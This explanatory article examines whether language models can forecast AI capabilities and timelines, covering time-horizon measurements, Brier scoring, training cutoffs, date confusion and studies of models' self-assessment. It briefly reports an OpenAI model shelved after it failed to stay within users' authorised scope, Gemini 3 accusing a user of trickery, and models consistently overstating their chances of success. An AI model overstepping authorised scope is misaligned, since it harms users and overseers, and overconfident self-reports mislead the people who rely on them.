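# Can an AI model forecast the capabilities and timelines of other AI systems?

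## What is being asked when a model is asked about other AI systems?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Researchers use surveys of experts, trend lines fitted to test results, and prediction markets. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some capability. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can also produce timelines, and they can describe rival models, their own abilities, and systems that nobody has built yet. How useful their answers are depends on which of these the user wants, which software produces them, and whether anyone has checked that software's earlier answers against what happened.

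A user who asks a chatbot when AI will be able to do a month of a programmer's work might get a year, say 2029, and three reasons: models keep getting better at long tasks, companies are spending heavily on computing power, and a few stubborn obstacles will slow progress a little. Real answers look similar. Shimabukuro (2025), the editor of an education website, asked eight chatbots in October 2025 when the "singularity" would come, meaning the moment when AI first surpasses human intelligence and improves itself. ChatGPT answered around 2040, give or take ten years. When Shimabukuro (2025) asked again in December, ChatGPT's headline year was 2034, and it gave three arguments: expert timelines had shortened, AI capabilities were growing fast, and hard bottlenecks remained. The estimate had moved six years earlier in two months, though 2034 is within October's margin. A handful of conversations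 on one editor's site can't show how well chatbots forecast, but they do show that the answers come as a date with a few supporting arguments.

### Four questions in one

The user who asks about a month of programming could want any of four things:

- What can this model do? Could the chatbot in the window finish a month-long programming job if the user handed it over today?
- What can another existing model do? The user may be typing into one company's product and wondering about a competitor's.
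- What will a coming system do? The next release from some developer might manage the job even if nothing on the market does.
- When will a system that can do it arrive?

Each of these questions calls for different evidence. For the model in the chat window, anyone with access can give it the job and check the work. The same test works for a competitor's model, and often somebody has already published the result, so the chatbot's task is closer to looking something up than to predicting. A coming system can't be tested yet, so the forecaster has to reason from earlier systems to one with different training. The answer may well be conditional, for example that the model will probably manage the job if its developer uses ten times the computing power. Forecasting the date also requires predicting what people will do, such as whether investors will keep paying and whether the developer or a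 government will hold back the release. If the chatbot answers with a year and three reasons, the user can't easily tell which parts rest on measurements and which on guesses.

The question must also define the capability. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, developed a way to do this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran AI models on the same tasks. Then they fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. On this scale, a month is 167 working hours.

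Forecast dates depend heavily on the success rate required. Kwa and colleagues found horizons four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Horizons on these tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so that difference is worth roughly 14 to 18 months of progress. Two forecasters who agree about everything else in AI can therefore name dates more than a year apart because one assumes 50% success and the other 80%. A faster trend would shrink the gap in proportion. Dates also depend on whose working time defines a month-long task. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

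A one-month horizon also doesn't mean that a machine could replace a programmer for a month. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements, the tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the human times correspond to a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge of the project. Most jobs are messier than these tasks. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. The user's question leaves these points open, and a chatbot can name a year without addressing them.

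### How a language model comes to answer

Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in each document. When a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this process involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" followed by the start of a worked solution. To continue that page correctly, a model needs the method of long multiplication.

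Pre-training produces a base model, which assigns a probability to each fragment that could come next in a text. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. To get answers, developers lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and have the model continue from the start of the assistant's reply. As Marks and colleagues explain, that alone makes a rudimentary chatbot. In post-training, developers take many such dialogues and adjust the weights to make helpful, accurate replies more probable and bad ones less probable. Human ratings guide some of this training, and automatic checks can grade answers in maths and code. But no automatic check in 2026 can grade a prediction about 2034, so a developer who wants to train a model on forecasts has to use questions whose outcomes are already known.

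Given the words "AI will be able to do this by", a language model assigns some probability to "2028" as the next word, some to "2030", and so on. These probabilities come from text written before the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, and from any changes made in post-training. A 30% probability that the next word is "2030" may be close to the real chance that the capability arrives in 2030, if the people who wrote the text were well informed, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer, which helps on hard problems, but they produce that reasoning by the same process, one fragment at a time.

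The procedure also has no built-in step that withholds a reply when evidence is missing. A model produces "I don't know" only when training has made that continuation probable enough. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training often discourages this reply. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be very bad at imitating the text it was supposed to learn. Later, most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Human raters may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes them as often preferring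 a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Guessing a birthday is a somewhat unfair comparison for forecasting AI progress. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never saw the date can only guess, but AI progress has trends from which a model might extrapolate sensibly. However, a guess and a sensible extrapolation both produce a specific year, so a reader can't tell them apart from the answer alone.

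### Bare models and forecasting systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. For forecasting, the useful distinction is between a bare model, which answers from its training alone, and a forecasting system, which is built to produce probabilities using a language model with search, instructions and often several cooperating copies.

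*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, with and without tools, on the same 230 events from a prediction market, a site where people bet on outcomes. A model without tools had only the question and its training. The tools let it search a collection of 18.8 million dated news articles, open the ones it selected, and use code to calculate averages or run simulations. A filter hid every article dated after the day of the forecast. Either way, the model gave a probability for each possible outcome, which the researchers could compare with what happened.

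Ordinary chatbots with web search fall between these two. Unlike bare models, they can read today's news, but search alone doesn't make them forecasting systems. ChatGPT's December answer to Shimabukuro cited several web pages. To support its argument about expert timelines, it quoted a sentence from Shimabukuro's October article, but that sentence was ChatGPT's own forecast from the same month.

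### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it attaches a probability to a claim with a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it came true, so an answer like "around 2034" can't be scored. For example, a model could give a probability of 0.8 that by the end of 2028 some AI model will have a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours on METR's tasks. Somebody would have to build longer tasks before even this forecast could be scored, because METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

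The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a study of models trained to forecast with search, enters 0.25 whenever a model declines to answer. A confident wrong guess therefore scores far worse than declining to answer, whereas the exam-style grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise gives both the same score.

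The score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score works out as (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Suppose the true probability is 0.8. Stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while rounding up to certainty gives 0.20. (Some studies add up the squared errors over every possible outcome, which doubles the figure on a yes-or-no question, so Brier scores from different studies may not be comparable.)

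A good score depends on two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Researchers often measure it by sorting forecasts into groups and averaging the gaps between each group's average stated probability and its observed frequency. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

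Either ability can exist without the other. If there are 100 questions about whether AI models will pass particular tests by the end of the year, and models pass 30 of the tests, the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) is 0.3.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate | 0.3 on all 100 | Perfect | 0.5 | 0.21 |
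| Informed | 0.9 on 20 tests, of which 18 fall; 0.15 on 80, of which 12 fall | Perfect | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Sorts well, states odd numbers | 0.6 on the 30 that fall; 0.5 on the 70 that do not | Poor | 1 | 0.22 |

The forecaster who states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone who wants to know which tests will fall. The forecaster in the bottom row sorts every question correctly but gets the worst Brier score of the three, because the stated probabilities are so far from the actual frequencies. A user who knew about this mismatch could correct for it, but one who took the probabilities at face value would do slightly worse than with the base rate. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from several models, also notes that a smaller calibration error doesn't necessarily bring a lower Brier score.

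An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with a baseline, a forecast that takes no insight to make. A baseline can be the base rate or the assumption that nothing changes, and for AI progress an obvious one is that the existing trend continues. A forecaster counts as reliable on a kind of question when its scored record on such questions beats a simple baseline. The record has to be long enough that luck can't explain it, since one event that was given an 80% chance and didn't happen proves almost nothing.

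The condition "of that same kind" is hard to meet. ForecastBench is a running test that puts questions about future events to AI models and to people. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects to treating results on one question type, the future values of regularly published data series, as proof of general forecasting skill. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusual accuracy, but the logical point holds regardless. Skill at predicting next month's figure in a data series doesn't necessarily carry over to predicting what an unreleased AI model will do. Forecasts of long timelines are even harder to check. The outcome of the user's question about the programmer's month may be years away, and a model released this year will have no scored record on questions with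 deadlines that far off. Evidence about its timelines has to come from questions that settle sooner, and it is uncertain how well skill on those carries over to longer ones.

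## What can a model know about AI systems newer than itself?

A forecast of AI progress starts from an estimate of where AI stands now, and a model without access to newer information usually gets that wrong. Its training data stops at a cutoff date, and by the time a user asks for a forecast, other companies have released stronger models that it has no information about. The estimate is out of date for several reasons, which need to be considered separately because some are easy to fix and others affect every forecaster, human or machine.

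### The last months before the cutoff

Developers often publish a single cutoff date for a model, but its knowledge can become less complete and reliable well before then. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave two dates for each Claude model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran through July 2025, but its knowledge was "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. The gap between the two dates varies by model. In Anthropic's spring 2026 listing, one model's dates were both in January 2026, while another's were five months apart.

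Training data thins out near a model's cutoff partly because people keep writing about any period for years afterward. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. A model whose data ends that month could learn from the announcement and the first reactions, but not from the later independent tests, the papers that used GPT-5 or the complaints of people who had worked with it for half a year. So a model has the least material on the newest systems, and much of that material probably comes from the companies selling them.

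A model's knowledge can also lag behind its newest training data because that data contains many older versions of the same text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term effective cutoff for the date that a model's knowledge of a source best matches. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and checked which month's wording each model predicted best. The developers of RedPajama, a family of open models, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in the training data, but the model best matched the wording of mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Web crawls, the bulk copies of the internet that supply much of the training text, contain many old versions of the same pages, and deduplication software missed many of them.

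Developers can prevent this mismatch between effective and expected cutoffs. The Pile, an older open training set, includes the same March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it best matched that version. Effective cutoffs also fell where researchers expected for New York Times articles, which aren't revised every month. The mismatch is worst for pages that editors keep revising, such as those on the state of AI.

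A newer test, *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), put 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to a large set of models and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic had declared a cutoff of January 2025. A change in the questions or in the public web seems the more likely cause of the 2023 drop, because a dozen models from nine developers show a drop in the same month. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that it may mark the end of a first round of training, with only selective additions later, but this is doubtful because nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data at the same time.

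The later drops differ between models, so they are better evidence about individual cutoffs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with a declared cutoff of July 2024, had only one drop, from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. After that date it declined to answer about a third of the questions and usually answered the rest incorrectly.

### From cutoff to release to use

After collecting the data, a developer still has to train the model, test it and decide to release it, so the model's knowledge is out of date by the time it is released. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives GPT-5's reported cutoff as September 2024, about eleven months before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page gives that model a cutoff of 31 August 2025, about six months before it was announced on 5 March 2026 (Willison, *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April for that model, which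 OpenAI began rolling out about four months later, on 3 September 2026.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 (reliable: January 2025) | September 2025 | 2 (reliable: 8) |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | March 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 |

OpenAI's gap has shrunk across its three models in the table, but people keep using a model long after its release. OpenAI lets developers lock a product to one dated version of GPT-5.4 so that its behaviour stays the same. The model's information then becomes more out of date each month, and the product's users may not know which model it runs.

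If the longest time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in the t months after a model's cutoff. GPT-5.4 came out 6.1 months after its cutoff. With a doubling time of four months, the longest time horizon had grown by a factor of 2^(6.1/4), or about 2.9, by that day. By the end of September 2026, thirteen months after the cutoff, the factor was 2^(13/4), or about 9.5.

The factor of 2.9 roughly fits the measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, or 3.4 times GPT-5's figure. That ratio is approximate because METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut recent values by up to 20%. GPT-5.4's training data predates both Claude models, as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at 16 hours or more in spring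 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which topped the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities in September. The factor of 9.5 is harder to check because, starting from GPT-5, it implies a horizon of about 34 hours, and METR doesn't trust its current tasks to measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

The doubling time is uncertain. The original estimate, by Kwa and colleagues, was seven months. METR's January update gave 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave about four months for the 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also gave about four months.

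| Doubling time | Growth by GPT-5.4's launch | Growth 13 months after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.3 times | 22 times |
| 4 months | 2.9 times | 9.5 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.6 times |

These factors describe growth in the length of software tasks, and other abilities may grow faster or slower. Even at the slowest rate, the model's knowledge of AI systems is badly out of date after a year.

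In principle a model could correct for this without any information about newer models. It could estimate the current frontier from GPT-5's 214 minutes, a doubling time and the number of months elapsed, but it would need today's date to count the months.

### Getting the year wrong

A model's weights don't record how much time has passed since training, so the model has the current date only if the surrounding software puts it into the conversation or a search returns it. Otherwise, the model will most likely treat the end of its training text as the present.

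AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its public release on the 18th, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Google had pre-trained the model on data only through 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's replies denied the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. Once the model was connected, its replies accepted the date and apologised. Another user, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave Gemini 3 a factual piece on recent events to edit. According to *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the model's written reasoning treated the piece as fiction set in 2025. This second case may be more worrying for forecasting, because a model that treats accurate news about AI as fiction could discount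 evidence missing from its training data.

Those two anecdotes concern one model, but there is also systematic evidence. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) tested 13 pre-trained models on openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". For early years, a model favours the past tense. The first year for which the present and future forms are more probable is, in effect, the model's current year. On average, that year was within about ten months of the end of the training data.

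Researchers also asked models for the year directly. Before post-training, OLMo 2, an open model, gave different years for different prompts, with averages between 2011 and 2016. After the first stage of post-training, it answered every prompt with 2023, the year its training data ended.

A model that is wrong about the current date can mislead users when it forecasts how many months away a milestone is. Suppose a model assumes it is August 2025 and a user asks how long it will be until AI reaches a ten-hour time horizon. If the horizon starts at 214 minutes and doubles every seven months, the answer is about ten months. A user who reads that in September 2026 will expect the milestone in mid-2027, although Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed it in February 2026. If the model had instead answered "mid-2026", the user would have seen that the predicted date had already passed.

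### Old text about weaker systems

Even a model with the right date has learned mostly from text about older AI. Much of the writing about chatbots available by August 2025 concerned systems one or two generations behind the best of that month. Training data also accumulates old web pages, as Cheng and colleagues found with Wikipedia. This plausibly lowers a model's estimates of AI ability, but the data also contains company announcements and excited predictions, so the net effect could differ between models and topics.

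The influence of old text is easier to see in models' answers about themselves. Pęzik and colleagues asked each model for its own cutoff. Of the 23 models whose developers had declared one, 17 gave an earlier date and none gave a later one. gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, almost three years before its declared cutoff. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and Claude 3 Opus, from a different company, also answered 2021. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that cautious post-training may explain the gpt-oss answer. Another possibility is that the web contains many ChatGPT conversations that mention September 2021, and later models learned to give the same answer.

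Names and version numbers raise the same difficulty. A model's pre-training data can't contain reviews of that model, because nobody had written them yet, and the developer may not have chosen its name. The model can reliably give its own name only if it learned the name in post-training or the developer states it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Otherwise, the most probable continuation may be the name of an older, much-discussed model. If the user then asks how the chatbot compares with its rivals, the model may describe obsolete systems instead.

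System prompts can contain mistakes too. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, fourteen months too early, and would not confirm anything later. Its replies gave the system prompt as the source of the date. Another participant reproduced the behaviour and thought the prompt was a plausible cause. A third got the model to provide news up to June 2025 without a web search, so it did have knowledge from after the cutoff it gave.

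### Plans that outsiders can't see

Companies keep some facts about coming systems private, such as which models are in training, how they did in internal tests and when they will go on sale, so these facts are missing from the training data. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the release (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal safety tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

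No outsider could have predicted the shelving from benchmark trends, because it depended on test results that only OpenAI had. Those trends were all upward, and GPT-6 Astra had begun rolling out only weeks earlier.

The case also shows that the arrival of a system that can do a task can mean either the date a developer builds it or the date the public can use it. GPT-6.1 Astra existed in September 2026 but was not publicly available by October, so a forecast that OpenAI would have built such a model by October would have been right, even though a forecast of public access by then would have been wrong. Someone who wants to know which tools they can buy next year needs the release date. The date when the model first runs inside the company may matter more to someone worried about dangerous capabilities. The gap between the two dates can grow when developers hold models back, and outsiders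 mainly see the release date.

Journalists and superforecasters don't know AI companies' private plans either. But they know what year it is and can read about a model released last week, so a bare model is at a disadvantage because of its training cutoff and its confusion about the date. Company insiders do know their own companies' plans, but this advantage is probably short-lived, because knowing which models are in training or planned helps little in forecasting 2032.

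### What nobody can know in advance

Insiders can't see all of the future either. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of human history by scientific means. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
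3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper reasoned that if people could work out today what they will discover tomorrow, they would already know it, leaving nothing to discover. He applied this to calculating machines as well as human scientists. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To make the prediction, that person has to explain what a wheel is, and so has already invented it.

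AI progress depends partly on discoveries, and a model can't describe a discovery in usable detail without making it. If a chatbot in 2026 could describe the training method behind the best systems of 2032 in enough detail to use, developers could start building with it right away. Asking a model what the next breakthrough will be therefore amounts to asking it to do AI research, and it can answer only if it can do that research.

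But the user who asks about a month of programming doesn't need to know the method. A forecaster can extrapolate a trend without knowing the discoveries that will keep it going. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, chip makers used it to plan generations of chips they didn't yet know how to manufacture. This is consistent with Popper's argument, which is about predicting what people will discover. He accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under given conditions.

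However, Popper warned against treating trends as laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and one that has held for centuries can change within a decade. For AI, those conditions include money, computing power and a steady supply of discoveries, and nobody can guarantee the discoveries. So the reply to Popper works only if those conditions continue.

METR's figures partly support both sides. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. A forecaster who applied the seven-month doubling time would have expected a little over three hours a year later, without knowing anything about the methods developers would use in between. The actual figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The forecaster would have been right that horizons would grow several-fold, but the estimate would have been too low by a factor of nearly four. A four-month doubling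 time would have given a closer estimate of eight hours, but in early 2025 it wasn't obvious that forecasters should use the faster rate.

### What web search can repair

Search can fill in what happened after the training cutoff and in the months just before it, which training data covers thinly, but only if the model searches. A forecasting system can start from METR's latest measurements, for example. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model with search may still not recognise that a question depends on the date. They asked a Llama model without search about lead levels in factory workers' blood, and it used older American standards without mentioning that a stricter European limit had appeared in February 2024. The answer to "Can AI do a day's programming work?" also depends on the date, though the question doesn't mention one, and a chatbot might well answer it from training alone.

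Search can also correct the year a model assumes, as it did for Gemini 3, but it is less clear how thorough the correction is. When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a year in the system prompt, the models they tested named that year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7% of cases. This suggests that a model can state the right year while part of its language still reflects the old one. The models tested were fairly small open models, and it is uncertain whether the leftover assumption affects forecasts.

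The imbalance towards older AI can be only partly corrected. Search can give the model this month's test results, but it can also return articles from 2023. The model still has to decide how much weight to give a few new pages relative to everything it learned in training. Search also can't tell a model which version it is, so the developer has to supply that in the system prompt or in training.

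Search can't find private plans until somebody publishes them. On 27 September 2026, a system with excellent search would probably still have expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but two days later a simple search would have corrected that expectation. Search can't find future discoveries either, but it can supply background knowledge that helps to predict them. Wu and colleagues found that searching earlier material improved models' forecasts of scientific advances but still left them with substantial errors.

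## Does a model know what it can do itself?

A training cutoff matters least when a user asks a chatbot whether it can do the task at hand, because the answer doesn't depend on what rival companies have released since. Researchers have tested such self-assessments for several years. Most models are somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they will complete, but they usually overestimate how often they will succeed.

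### Early tests on questions and answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion weights in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using two measures. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has already produced is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it gives that it will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer.

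The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) was the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its next output. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words, maths problems and programming. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty worked examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were correct far more often than the model's answers overall. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

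P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, required training. The model answered each trivia question 30 times, and an extra output attached to the model learned to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. On trivia questions it hadn't seen, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

P(IK) was often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task. After training on trivia, it still separated the arithmetic problems the model could solve from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its probabilities on new tasks were mostly too low. It did worst at predicting whether the model could guess the last word of a passage, with a Brier score of 0.43, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Adding last-word, arithmetic and programming questions to the training lowered that score to 0.11. But on maths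 word problems, which neither round of training included, P(IK) went from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so a user couldn't have corrected its errors on unfamiliar tasks by always adding or subtracting the same amount.

These results also came mostly from base models. When Kadavath's team checked models post-trained on human ratings, calibration looked very poor. A single fixed adjustment that flattened the probabilities largely repaired it on three tests. Chatbot users don't normally see these internal probabilities. If they ask how likely the chatbot is to succeed, they get a percentage that it writes in its answer.

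### Predicting success before trying

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested percentages of this kind. They focused mainly on in-advance confidence, the probability of success a model states before it attempts a task. This matters more than confidence in a finished answer when an attempt is expensive or a failure does damage.

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The researchers showed a model each task, warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake, and asked only for its percentage chance of success. The model then attempted the task in a separate conversation. The researchers tested Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. They had to switch off hidden reasoning where it existed, because a model could otherwise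 have solved the whole task before giving its estimate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the same models would predict with reasoning switched on.

Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most did better than chance at discrimination, meaning that they gave higher percentages to the tasks they could solve. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor discrimination showed a trend of improvement with general ability. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve, but most still discriminated less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.

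### What overconfidence costs

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. It stated its probability of success before each decision. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

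The contracts came from a pool of 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every model had solved and a pool of 193 that every model had failed. A trial had nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, which makes 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences. Each model went through all of them, so half of the contracts were solvable overall. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the pools, so these two models got slightly modified versions.

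If a contract earns $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, its expected profit is 2p − 1 dollars, where p is the probability of success. At a stated success probability of 80%, the expected profit is 60 cents per contract, or $5.40 if the model accepts all nine. If the model actually succeeds half the time, its expected profit is zero. With perfect foresight, it would accept only the solvable half and average 50 cents per contract offered, or $4.50 over nine.

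The same overconfidence would lose money if the penalty were larger. If a failure cost $2, a model that estimated its chance of success at 80% would expect to gain 40 cents per contract (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $2) and accept. If its true success rate were 50%, it would lose an average of 50 cents per contract.

Better calibration can raise profits even if a model gets no better at predicting which contracts are more likely to succeed. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on half the contracts and succeeds on 70% of those, and estimates 70% on the rest and succeeds on 30%. Its average estimate is 80%, but its average success rate is 50%. Since both estimates are above the break-even point of 50%, it accepts every contract and earns nothing overall. Lowering every estimate by 30 points would leave its AUROC at 0.70, but the model would then accept only the better half and earn an average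 of 20 cents per contract offered.

In the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they declined more. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

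No model became fully calibrated. Every model's average predicted success stayed above 50% through the ninth contract, even though half the contracts were unsolvable and the models had been told that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

The models' decisions were mostly rational given these estimates. At each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for a stated probability above which a model accepted contracts and below which it refused them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all decisions. The models were also somewhat risk-averse, which explains how a small drop in confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted. For example, a model with a 75% cut-off would accept contracts when its estimates were 80% but refuse them all if its estimates fell to 70%.

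This suggests that the stated percentages inform the model's decisions, and that better estimates would lead to better decisions. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model wrote its percentage before its decision in the same reply. Some of the consistency may come from the model writing a decision to fit the number it had just given.

### Confidence during the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested models on longer tasks, using 499 of the 500 reported problems in existing software that make up SWE-bench Verified. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or code, and estimated its chance of success after each one. The researchers told the model that they were judging the accuracy of these estimates rather than its fixes. They let reasoning models reason in this experiment, because no one can finish these tasks without tools.

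For most of the ten models, estimates did not improve as the model learned more about the problem. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Just four models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

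The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap between the two widened early and then narrowed. Several of the models recovered some of this ability when the researchers asked for a final estimate after submission.

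In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. A separate copy of the same model made each estimate. It could inspect the code but not run it.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after finishing |
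|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Here confidence fell during the work and rose again once there was a finished fix to review. The fall did little to indicate whether an attempt would fail, because confidence dropped by about the same amount in successful and failed attempts. Three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was even below its actual success rate.

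The opposite trend in the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested may come from a difference in method rather than a change in newer models' behavior. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work for its estimates, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy review partial work and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. That prompt alone might have lowered the estimates.

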